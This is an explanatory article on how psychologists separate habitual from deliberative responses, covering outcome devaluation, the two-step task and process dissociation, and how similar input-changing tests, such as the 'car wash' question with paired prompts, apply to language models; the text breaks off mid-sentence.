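# Telling habitual from deliberative responses in AI systems by changing the input

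## What are habitual and deliberative responses, and what could they be in a language model?

A habitual response is one that a familiar cue triggers, whether or not it still serves the goal or fits the facts. A deliberative response depends on the relevant facts and goals, so it changes when they do. Psychologists developed this distinction for people and laboratory animals, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, mostly to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The two kinds of response often look the same from outside. For example, a driver who takes the usual road to work may or may not have thought about the traffic that morning. To tell the two apart, researchers change something in the situation and watch whether the response changes with it.

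A short arithmetic problem illustrates the difference between habitual and deliberative responses. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents.

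*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives several reasons to think that 10 cents comes to mind first. Nearly everyone who missed the problem gave that answer. People who got it right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, estimating that 92% of people would solve it, compared with an estimate of 62% among those who answered 5 cents. Frederick also tested a second version, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The method is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), yet people missed this version far less often. Both the objects and the numbers differ, so the comparison cannot show which feature of the original misleads people. The most likely cause is the total of $1.10,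 which splits easily into a dollar and 10 cents.

### Habit and goal-directed action

Psychologists use "habit" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it means anything someone does often. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* defines a habit as a response that is triggered by a stimulus in the environment and does not depend on how desirable its outcome currently is. A goal-directed action depends on the person or animal anticipating the outcome and evaluating it, so it can change as soon as the outcome loses its appeal. In the classic test, outcome devaluation, researchers make a reward worthless after training and check whether the action that earned it continues.

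Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe a professor who walks up to the door he has used for years, even though he knows it recently closed for renovation. On their account, repeating a rewarded action in a stable setting links the two in memory, and the setting later brings the action to mind independently of the original goal. The computational model in *Habits without values* goes further by letting repetition strengthen an action directly, with no record of what the action achieved. People can still override a habit, as the professor does when he notices his mistake and finds another door.

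A habit isn't necessarily a mistake. Wood and colleagues point out that someone who always buckles a seatbelt is safer for it, even if they don't think about safety when they do it. The main practical difficulty in telling habitual from deliberative responses is that when the habit and the goal would lead to the same action, the action alone doesn't show which of them produced it.

In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) distinguish habitual from deliberative actions by whether they vary with the setting or with the outcome. In their example, Tom has a beer every day after work. If he drinks to get drunk, any other drink of the same strength would do. If the beer is a habit, he drinks it even when he doesn't want to get drunk, but he would not have drunk it at another time or place. Most actions vary somewhat with both setting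 and outcome, so the difference is one of degree. Wood and colleagues likewise find no sharp boundary between weak and strong habits.

Some psychologists reject the contrast altogether. Kruglanski and Szumowska, in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (2020), argue that habits respond to changes in the value of a goal, but more slowly, because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. Wood and colleagues reply that this view can't be refuted, because its defenders can propose another goal whenever an experiment rules one out. Eder and Dignath take an intermediate position, since in their review a strong enough devaluation did disrupt actions prompted by a cue. Both camps expect well-practised behaviour to adjust less readily than other behaviour, and a test can measure that without settling the dispute.

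The bat-and-ball error is not strictly a habit in this sense, because nobody has earned rewards for years by answering "10 cents", and no reward has lost its value. The person neglects a fact, given in the words "more than the ball". The definitions at the start of this section are broad enough to cover both habits and errors like this one. In both, a salient feature of the situation (the cue) suggests a response, and something else determines whether that response is right. When that something else is a fact, we call it a constraint. The bat-and-ball problem states its constraint, but often the person or model has to supply it.

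### Automatic and controlled, fast and slow

Two other pairs of terms make a similar distinction. *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) distinguished controlled from automatic processing. Controlled processing demands attention, usually goes one step at a time and is easy to redirect. Automatic processing takes long practice to build, is hardly impaired when there is more to search through, and is difficult to change or suppress. In one experiment, four people memorised four consonants and then watched for them in a rapid series of frames, each showing two letters. The targets always came from one half of the alphabet and the distracting letters from the other. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they caught rose from just over 50% to about 90%.

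After 2,100 trials the experimenters swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants. Performance fell well below that of complete beginners, and participants needed about 2,100 more trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 when they first learned the task. There were only four participants, but the drop was large and happened even though they knew about the swap, so knowing that a response has become wrong is evidently not enough to stop it.

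The better-known pair is System 1 and System 2, popularized by Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is supposed to be fast, effortless and unconscious, and System 2 slow, effortful and conscious. The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that these features do not reliably occur together. For example, a process can be fast and deliberate, or slow and automatic.

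Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend the idea of two kinds of thinking but concede much of this objection. They have replaced the labels System 1 and System 2 with Type 1 and Type 2 processes, partly because the old labels suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They now define the difference by only a few features. Type 2 processing needs working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and involves supposing things without believing them. Type 1 processing runs by itself and needs no working memory. Differences in speed, awareness and correctness are typical but do not define the two types. They list as fallacies the beliefs that fast thinking must be Type 1 and that Type 1 thinking causes all errors. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* finds no solid ground for assuming that fast, intuitive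 thought can never produce certain responses.

In the bat-and-ball problem, an accountant may see at once that the ball costs 5 cents, while someone else may spend a minute defending the wrong answer of 10 cents. Classifying their responses by speed would wrongly label the accountant's habitual and the other person's deliberative. Asking what the answer depends on is safer, and the question also makes sense for a machine with no awareness to report and no human-like working memory.

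### How a language model produces an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the probability of a whole answer y to an input x as a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

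p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model trained only to predict text in this way is called a base model. Given the bat-and-ball problem, it may answer, or it may continue with another puzzle, as a page of puzzles would. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Either stage of training can give the model a tendency. Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, a line such as "2x = 0.10" can affect what follows, though it may not.

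Labeling a language model "System 1" or "System 2" doesn't establish whether a particular answer depended on the facts of the case. Roitman calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text step by step and can write out reasoning. The same book reports the view of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that deep learning mainly does what System 1 does. These descriptions don't really conflict, because Roitman offers the labels as an analogy for how systems compute.

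The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model tends to do. Researchers can ask the same question many times. If a model answers "yes" in 70 runs out of 100, its probability of "yes" is around 0.7, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.05. More precise estimates require many more runs. Roitman calculates that, in the worst case, it takes 97 runs to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points and 9,604 to estimate it to within one.

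Where the developer gives access to the probabilities, researchers can read them directly, usually as log-probabilities (their logarithms). Suppose a model gives "10" a probability of 0.60 and "5" a probability of 0.30, and a change in the wording moves these to 0.50 and 0.45. The most likely answer is still "10", but the log-probability of "5" has risen from −1.20 to −0.80, so the new wording had an effect. This is the closest equivalent in a model to Frederick's crossed-out 10s, which showed that people were drawn to an answer they did not finally give.

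People use the word "habit" for three different things in a language model, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others:

- **A tendency fixed in training.** Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and the resulting tendency turns up in every conversation. A model that has met the bat-and-ball problem many times in its training text may produce "5 cents" whenever something resembles it. This comes closest to the professor and the door.
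- **A pattern picked up within one conversation.** After twenty questions whose answer was B, a model may lean towards B on the twenty-first. The weights have not changed, and a new conversation starts without the pattern.
- **An answer without written reasoning.** This describes how much text came before the answer. It leaves open what the answer depended on, for much the same reason that speed does in people.

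A rat presses a lever for food, and an experimenter can make that food less desirable. An ordinary chat gives a model no such reward, so the experimenter has to change the goal in the instructions or the facts in the question instead of the value of the outcome.

### What changing the input can show

A deliberative answer should change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. A habitual answer should stay the same as long as the cue is present, and may change when the cue changes even if nothing relevant has. A test needs to vary both relevant and irrelevant details, as four hypothetical ways of answering the bat-and-ball problem show. A model could work out the price, subtract the smaller sum from the larger, recite "5 cents" for anything that looks like this puzzle, or recite "5 cents" only for the exact wording and subtract otherwise.

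| Version of the problem | Works it out (always right) | Subtracts | Recites "5 cents" | Recites if wording is familiar, else subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A notebook and a pen, same sums | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| "The bat costs $1.00", without "more than the ball" | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Total raised to $1.30 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 30 |

On the original problem, three of the four ways of answering give the right answer, and two of those three recite it. Renaming the objects should not change the answer, and it doesn't when the model is working the problem out, subtracting or plain reciting. A stable answer therefore doesn't by itself show which of these three produced it.

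Cutting the words "more than the ball" should change the answer from 5 cents to 10. A method that works out the price will make this change, but so will one that recites a memorized answer only when the wording is familiar, which gets the new answer right by luck. A change in the right direction therefore doesn't show which method was used, and telling the two apart takes another version of the problem, such as the renamed one. A wrong method can also respond to a relevant number. If the total in the original problem rises to $1.30, subtraction gives 30 cents instead of 10, but the correct answer is 15.

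Passing all four versions would show that the model's answer depends on the right facts in these cases. A model using a more sophisticated shortcut might still pass, but each new version leaves fewer shortcuts that would work.

A failure is no easier to interpret, since an answer may stay the same only because the change never registered. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found that people in one kind of habit experiment were more likely to look habitual when they had misunderstood the instruction that made a reward worthless. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, ask for both evidence against goal-directed control and positive evidence that the stimulus controls the response before calling a rat's response a habit. For a model that answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem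 can supply the positive evidence. A model that fails both may simply be bad at the algebra. If it solves the banana and bagel but still misses the bat and ball, it can do the algebra, and the familiar-looking numbers are the more likely cause of the error.

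## How do psychologists tell habit from deliberation, and how well do their tests work on people?

Psychologists mostly tell habit from deliberation in one of two ways. They change an action's value or its results and check whether people adjust, or they take away the time and attention that deliberation needs and see which responses remain. Some of these methods work well in rats but less consistently in people, and the two best-known tests have repeatedly failed to show that practice makes a person's action more habitual.

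### Making the reward worthless, or the action pointless

Outcome devaluation goes back to experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the rat want the pellets less, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them, usually with an injection of lithium chloride. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. The pellets are withheld because a rat that received them could learn on the spot that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without them, the rat has a reason to press less only if it remembers that pressing used to earn pellets and takes into account that it now wants them less.

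*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarises the usual pattern in rats. After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food they have gone off than for one they still like, so their pressing is goal-directed. After extensive training, they press whether or not they still like the food, so their pressing is habitual. Human versions of the test use keys or pedals, and experimenters often devalue the reward by telling people it has become worthless.

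Contingency degradation leaves the reward as attractive as ever and changes whether the action brings it about. Researchers measure the link between the two as

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action),

the probability of a reward after the action minus its probability without the action. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people to press a key for coins. During training, a press in any one-second window brought coins with probability 0.6, and doing nothing brought none, so ΔP was 0.6. At test, a press still paid with probability 0.6, but doing nothing paid with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, someone who presses every second can now expect about 72 rewards, while someone who never presses can expect about 108. A person who is after the coins should therefore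 stop, and a person acting from habit should carry on.

ΔP should fall below zero, because if it drops only from 0.6 to 0.3 and pressing costs nothing, pressing is still the best way to get coins, and someone who carries on may be acting sensibly. Molinero and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) pressed more than others after the link weakened. The extra presses came mainly in blocks where ΔP was low but still positive.

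The evidence is mixed, but some experiments found that longer training makes rats less able to adjust to a changed contingency, much as it makes them less sensitive to devaluation. The two tests are not interchangeable, because damage to hippocampal structures can leave a rat unable to adjust to a changed contingency while it still responds normally to devaluation.

### The two-step task

Both of those tests make one large change after training. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that tests people continually while they learn. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y 30% of the time. Choosing B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own slowly drifting chance of paying out money.

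The useful trials are the ones where a choice leads to the less likely screen. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on Y and wins money there. A person who simply repeats whatever ended in a reward will now favour A. Researchers call this model-free learning, because it uses no model of how the task works. A person who knows which symbol usually leads where will favour B instead, because the win makes Y seem more valuable and B is more likely to lead there. If the win raises the value of Y by d, the expected value of A rises by 0.3d and that of B by 0.7d. Researchers call this second strategy model-based learning. The table shows how each outcome affects the chance of choosing A again.

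| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen (X), reward | Goes up | Goes up |
| Usual screen (X), no reward | Goes down | Goes down |
| Unusual screen (Y), reward | Goes up | Goes down |
| Unusual screen (Y), no reward | Goes down | Goes up |

The 17 people in the experiment, who each completed about 200 trials, showed signs of both strategies. Overall, a reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. Daw and colleagues modelled each person's choices as a weighted mixture of the two strategies. The median weights were 61% for model-free learning and 39% for model-based learning, but they varied considerably between people.

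The 61% may not measure habit, although many researchers have read it that way. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, reviews the objections. The main one is that a model-free learner still prefers actions because of their past value, whereas a habit in the strict sense involves no such evaluation.

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested the connection directly in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. They had 90 people play two versions of the task concurrently, one for gold coins and one for silver. After 200 trials they announced that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would earn nothing, although each choice still cost one cent. People whose earlier choices had been more model-based were better at withholding choices that could earn only worthless coins. The degree to which their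 earlier choices had been model-free made practically no difference. De Wit and colleagues cite another study with the same result. The two-step task therefore seems to measure some aspect of goal-directed control but very little of the strength of a habit.

Someone with a low model-based score may still be able to plan. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that planning on this task does not improve performance over model-free learning, so the person may have found that it isn't worth the effort.

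### Taking away time and attention

If habitual responses are ready sooner than deliberative ones, people should give more of them when they have to answer quickly. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in an experiment that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe. People learned which of several responses went with each of four stimuli, either in a single session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. People who had practised for four days gave the old response more often than those who had practised for one session, but only when they had little time to prepare, roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds according to Molinero and colleagues. With more time, the effect of practice disappeared, so a test without a deadline would not have detected the habit.

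A habit can also slow a correct response without preventing it. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* describes a game by David Luque and colleagues in which people give cookies to one of two aliens in exchange for diamonds worth 5, 10 or 100 points. The experimenters then devalue some of the diamonds. They measure habit by how much longer people take to respond correctly when the diamond has lost its value than when it has kept it. After three days of training, this delay was larger for well-practised responses when people had to answer within half a second, but not when they had four seconds.

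Cognitive load tests work like deadlines, but they use a second task to take up attention instead of limiting time. The second task should impair deliberative responses but not habitual ones. In a 2006 experiment, Wim De Neys asked people to judge whether conclusions followed logically from their premises while they held a pattern of dots in memory. Remembering a complicated pattern made them less accurate when a conclusion's believability conflicted with its logical validity, but had little effect when the two agreed. This difference matters because a load that merely made people misread the problems should have reduced accuracy on both kinds. Ross Otto and colleagues later had people do the two-step task alongside a second task, and people's choices under load looked more model-free.

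A deadline or a mental load shows how a group of people respond when they cannot deliberate much, while the two-response method records both a quick answer and a considered one from each person. Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced the method in 2011. They asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked over a final answer. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and were more likely to change it.

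People might deliberate before they give their "first" answer. Bence Bago and De Neys tried to rule this out by adding both a short deadline and a memory load to the first stage. In seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, published in 2019, they found that many of the people who ended with the right answer, 5 cents, had already given it under pressure. The traditional account is that people who solve the problem first think of 10 cents and then correct themselves. Suppose that 20 people out of 100 finish with 5 cents and 12 of them also started with it. Thinking longer then corrected only eight people, but a researcher who recorded only final answers would have credited deliberation with all 20.

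Some people evidently see the answer at once, like the accountant in the earlier example. But a quick "5 cents" may come from having seen the puzzle before, so an experimenter would also have to change the prices to check for that.

### Separating two influences with two instructions

The methods described so far are meant to find conditions in which one kind of processing dominates. Larry Jacoby, a memory researcher, thought that almost every task involves a mixture of the two, and in 1991 he proposed a method called process dissociation to estimate how much each contributes. It compares a condition in which automatic and controlled influences favor the same response with one in which they favor opposite responses.

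Suppose people read a list of words that includes "garden" and later complete the fragment "gar___". Having read the word recently makes it come to mind more easily, even for people who do not remember reading it. This is an example of repetition priming. Under the inclusion instruction, people complete the fragment with a word from the list, or with the first word they think of if they can't remember one. Under the exclusion instruction, they must use a word that was *not* on the list, such as "garlic".

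Let C be the probability that a person consciously remembers the word and can act on that memory. Let A be the probability that the word comes to mind automatically. Under inclusion, people write "garden" if they remember it, or if they don't remember it but it comes to mind anyway. Under exclusion, people who remember the word avoid it, so it appears only when memory fails and the automatic influence gets through:

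P(inclusion) = C + A(1 − C)

P(exclusion) = A(1 − C)

Subtracting one from the other leaves C, and A then follows from the exclusion condition:

C = P(inclusion) − P(exclusion)

A = P(exclusion) / (1 − C)

If people write the listed word 80% of the time under inclusion and 30% of the time under exclusion, then C = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and A = 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The automatic influence is twice the exclusion rate because conscious memory kept it from showing on half of the occasions.

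In 1993 Jacoby, Jeffrey Toth and Andrew Yonelinas found that when people read the words while doing something else, C fell sharply and A hardly changed. Divided attention should have this effect if the formulas separate the two processes as intended.

The calculation rests on assumptions that critics have disputed ever since. C and A must have the same values under both instructions. They must also be independent, so that a word people remember consciously is just as likely as any other to come to mind automatically. In the example, the estimate of 0.6 comes entirely from the half of occasions on which conscious memory failed. If words also came to mind automatically 80% of the time in the other half, the true value of A would be 0.7, but the two observed percentages would not change. Words that are easier to remember consciously probably also come to mind automatically more often, so it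 is safer to compare estimates between conditions than to take a single value of A literally.

### Does practice make people less flexible?

Most theories of habit predict that practice strengthens habits, so a good test should detect more habit after more practice. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show this in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, M&Ms and Fritos, for either one day or three. They then ate as much of one snack as they wanted. Afterwards, those with one day of practice pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

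This was still the only such demonstration in people when de Wit and colleagues published their five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016. In two of them they tried to repeat Tricomi's procedure, and in the other three they used different tasks. The last column of the table gives a Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit the hypothesis that practice did not affect flexibility than the hypothesis that it did. Values near 1 favour neither hypothesis.

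| People | Task and devaluation | Practice compared | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock; experimenters disconnect the electrodes on one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise; experimenters remove one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| 43 | Press keys for coins; a "stock market crash" makes some coins count against the player | 32 and 160 trials per signal | 4.0 |
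| 64 | Press keys for M&Ms or Fritos; participants eat one snack until they want no more | 1 or 3 days | 4.0 |
| 51 | Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn; participants eat one snack until they want no more | 1 or 3 days | 3.7 |

People adjusted to the devaluation in every experiment. In the shock experiment, for example, responding fell by 74% when the shock could no longer happen and by only 2% when it still could. Groups often differed greatly in how much they had practiced. In the two snack experiments, the three-day groups had pressed the keys on average 8,642 and 11,407 times, compared with about 1,900 and 2,100 times for the one-day groups, but they adjusted about as well as the one-day groups did.

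Of the five experiments, the shock and noise experiments provide little evidence on their own, as their Bayes factors show. In the noise experiment, people given 48 trials seemed less flexible than people given 4, but people given 96 did not, which is hard to explain as an effect of practice. The other three experiments are more convincing, though a Bayes factor of four is only moderate evidence.

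Several explanations of the failures are also consistent with the idea that practice builds habits. People in the snack experiments kept pressing somewhat for the snack they had tired of, so they may all have had some habit, the strength of which did not change with practice. Three days may also be too short. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. Finally, Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which might have made deliberation harder. This explanation has since become less plausible, because Rani Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment inside a scanner and found no effect of practice. Eva Pool and colleagues also found no effect in a study at several sites.

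Contingency degradation tests have also failed to detect stronger habits after more practice. Molinero and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 people. Over three days, each person practised with one cue for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for 6. The experimenters then made pressing counterproductive, in the way described earlier. In the first experiment, pressing fell from 90% of the one-second windows to 38% for the heavily practised cue, and from 88% to 36% for the other. The Bayes factors in favour of no difference between the cues were about 7, 6 and 2.6 in the three experiments.

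In the first experiment, people tested on the heavily practised cue did seem more persistent during the first block in which pressing had become counterproductive, before they had experienced such a change with either of these two cues (p = 0.062). The researchers ran the third experiment largely to follow this up. With 147 people, the difference nearly disappeared, and the data favoured no effect by about 4.5 to 1.

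A plausible reason for all these failures is that the tests make deliberation too easy. People can usually take their time, and they only have to withhold a response. The tasks of Hardwick and Luque, which did detect an effect of practice, imposed a deadline and required people to replace the old response with another one. Yue Du and Adrian Haith have argued that practice makes the choice of a response habitual much more readily than the decision whether to respond at all. If they are right, habit is least likely to appear in a test where people only have to stop pressing.

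Experimenters can also test a habit that people already have, instead of trying to train one in a few days. In *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020) had students press a key when a "go" light appeared and hold back at a "stop" light. Half of the 50 students saw green and red lights, and the other half saw blue and purple. Every student did the task twice, with the meanings of the two colours swapped between the two rounds. Students wrongly pressed more often when green meant stop than when red did, while swapping blue and purple made no difference.

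Blue and purple show how hard the swap is without a familiar rule. The familiar rule helped students, but breaking it was not clearly harder than learning a new one, since students did about as well with green as the stop signal as others did with blue or purple. Ceceli and colleagues suggest that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. The colours may also have worked through their meaning rather than through a practised response, since people don't learn to press computer keys at traffic lights. In a later experiment, telling students how well they were doing and offering them money removed the effect of the swap, which again suggests that people can override a familiar response when they have good reason to.

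### When a goal-directed action looks like a habit

Pool's and Gera's teams failed to find an effect of practice. Most of their participants, including about two thirds of the sample in Pool's study, hardly adjusted to the devaluation after only one day of practice. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits within a single day, so further practice adds nothing.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it during the test and could save it for later. They might also have pressed because they thought a higher score was better or because they had nothing else to do. In each case, pressing serves a goal.

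To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth real money. After training, a message announced a crisis, and from then on one of the two would reduce the participant's earnings. Of the 107 students, 55 had practised for two blocks on a single day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. Practice again had no significant effect on how well they adjusted (p = 0.17), but this time most of them did adjust. A statistical grouping like the one Pool had used put 71 of the 107 in the more flexible group, including 40 of the 52 with more practice (77%) and 31 of the 55 with less (56%). If the less flexible students had been acting from habit, the students with more practice should have been less likely to be in the flexible group.

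After the announcement, the students also rated how pleasant they found the two outcomes, and those who saw a bigger difference changed their behaviour more (rank correlation 0.32). When the researchers reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies, they found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between the change in people's behaviour and how much their liking for the devalued snack fell relative to the other snack. Correlations of this size suggest that weak devaluation explains some of the apparent habits and leaves much unexplained, though ratings are a rough measure of what people want. The new experiment changed the kind of reward as well as the strength of the devaluation, and it had no comparison group that ate snacks.

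Even the way flexibility is scored can make people look habitual when they aren't. The score is the change in pressing for the outcome that kept its value minus the change in pressing for the one that lost it. Someone who keeps pressing three times a second for the valued outcome and drops from three to zero for the devalued one scores 3. Someone who does the same from a starting rate of 0.2 presses a second scores 0.2, which is close to the zero scored by a person who ignored the devaluation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the method had classed some people in their own data as insensitive to devaluation even though they never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test.

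Molinero and colleagues ran into a form of the same problem. After each block, they asked people how far pressing caused or prevented the coins, on a scale from 100 to −100. When pressing had become counterproductive, the average rating was negative, as it should have been, but individual ratings varied widely. People who still believed that pressing brought coins pressed more, so they were acting on a mistaken belief.

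### What a failed test shows

Even when the devaluation works, everyone understands it and the scoring is sound, some people keep responding for a worthless reward. They may have a strong habit, or their habit may be ordinary and their goal-directed control too weak to override it, as most people would. Gillan and colleagues note that a devaluation test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

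Jacoby's formulas show why a devaluation test cannot separate the strength of a habit (A) from the strength of control (C). The test resembles the exclusion condition, because the practised response is now wrong and appears only when control fails. If a person persists on 30% of trials, the result fits C = 0.5 and A = 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It fits C = 0.25 and A = 0.4 equally well, since 0.4 × 0.75 is also 0.3, though the habit is then weaker and control much weaker. An inclusion condition would separate the two cases, with rates of 0.80 and 0.55, but a devaluation test has no equivalent.

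This ambiguity affects how researchers interpret the behavior of people with OCD, who tend to do worse on devaluation tests. Researchers have often taken this as a sign that people with OCD form habits too easily, but De Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control is the better explanation. In one study, patients' test performance was related to how well they knew which action earned which outcome, but not to how well they knew which action went with which stimulus. If strong habits were the cause, performance should have been related to knowledge of the stimulus-action pairs. De Wit and colleagues also suggest that devaluation tests mostly measure goal-directed control, since the five experiments found no effect of practice.

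Watson and colleagues add that someone who fails the test may simply be confused, apathetic, or trying out other responses because the rewards have stopped. In a devaluation test, researchers infer a habit when they find no difference between responses for the valued and devalued outcomes. A small or noisy experiment is more likely to miss a real difference, which makes researchers more likely to infer a habit by mistake.

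Positive evidence of habit has to show that a particular stimulus triggers a particular response. Turner and Balleine showed this in 20 rats. One combination of light and sound signalled that pressing the left lever would earn sucrose pellets, and another signalled the same for the right lever. Because both levers earned the same food, the rats could not choose between them by thinking about which food they wanted. The researchers then used lithium chloride to make the pellets unpleasant for half of the rats. When tested without pellets, these rats pressed as much as the others did, and both groups mostly pressed the lever that matched the signal. Confusion would not explain why they chose the correct lever. The devaluation had worked, because the same rats pressed much less once the pellets returned.

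In a second experiment, with 23 rats, one of the two signals led to rewards only half the times it appeared during the last three training sessions. The rats became sensitive to devaluation during that signal but remained insensitive during the reliable one. Because the same rats could act with a goal in one situation and from habit in the other, a general lack of goal-directed control is unlikely to explain their habits. However, the insensitive responses may not have been habits, since lithium may have put the rats off the taste of the pellets while they were pressing for something else about them, such as relief from hunger.

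Researchers have yet to repeat this design in people. The nearest human equivalent is Hardwick's experiment, in which two of the four stimuli later required a different response. A confused or rushed person could make any of the possible mistakes, but someone with a habit should make the mistake of giving the response that used to be correct for that stimulus.

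## Does the answer change when the deciding fact changes?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's chatbot that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, but he should drive because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The short distance is the cue, and the need to bring the car is the constraint, which is unstated because most people would take it for granted.

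In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) repeated the question for Opper, a company that gives software developers access to models from many providers. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Over ten further runs, only five chose it every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the question online, 71.5% said "drive".

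IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* reports that some people on social media thought the question was too vague. Chris Hay, a scientist at the company, instead said that the models that failed were typically small or had reasoning mode switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly fit this explanation. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered "drive" in eight of ten runs and the non-reasoning version in none, but Kimi K2 Thinking answered "drive" in only two.

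### Why "drive" is ambiguous evidence

A model can answer "drive" without taking the constraint into account, as Perplexity's Sonar did on Wunderlich's first run. Its reasoning was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk". A model might also be biased towards "drive" in any question of this form, or repeat an answer found online.

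Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities in *The Model Says Walk* by asking a second question, in which the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The user no longer needs to bring the car, so the answer should change to "walk". A model with a general bias towards driving will still output "drive". The two questions are paired prompts, meaning that they differ only in the fact that should decide the answer.

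Li and colleagues call the version with the constraint Active and the version without it Removed. Let pA be the probability that a model picks the constrained answer (here, "drive") in the Active version, and pR the probability that it picks the same answer in the Removed version. They define four measures:

Selectivity: S = pA − pR

Balanced accuracy: ½ × (pA + (1 − pR)) = (1 + S) / 2

Over-activation: pR

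Under-activation: 1 − pA

Over-activation means applying a constraint that isn't there, and under-activation means missing one that is. For a model that always says "drive", pA and pR are both 1. Its selectivity is 0, its balanced accuracy is 0.5, its over-activation is 1 and its under-activation is 0, but a test with only the Active question would give it a perfect score. Selectivity is also 0 for a model that always says "walk" and for one that picks between the two answers with equal probability.

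Accuracy on Active questions exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two error rates:

pA − (1 + S) / 2 = ½ × (over-activation − under-activation)

A test without Removed questions therefore gives too high a score to any model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them. Jacoby used the same subtraction to estimate how much people consciously remembered. Li and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from it, since S shows whether an answer depends on the constraint but not how the model arrives at it.

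### Moving the car wash further away

The gift card removes the constraint and leaves the cue alone. Li and colleagues also did the opposite, varying the cue while the constraint stayed in force. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3 in four sizes (4B, 8B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They did not let the models write a response. Instead, they read the probabilities of the two possible answers and computed

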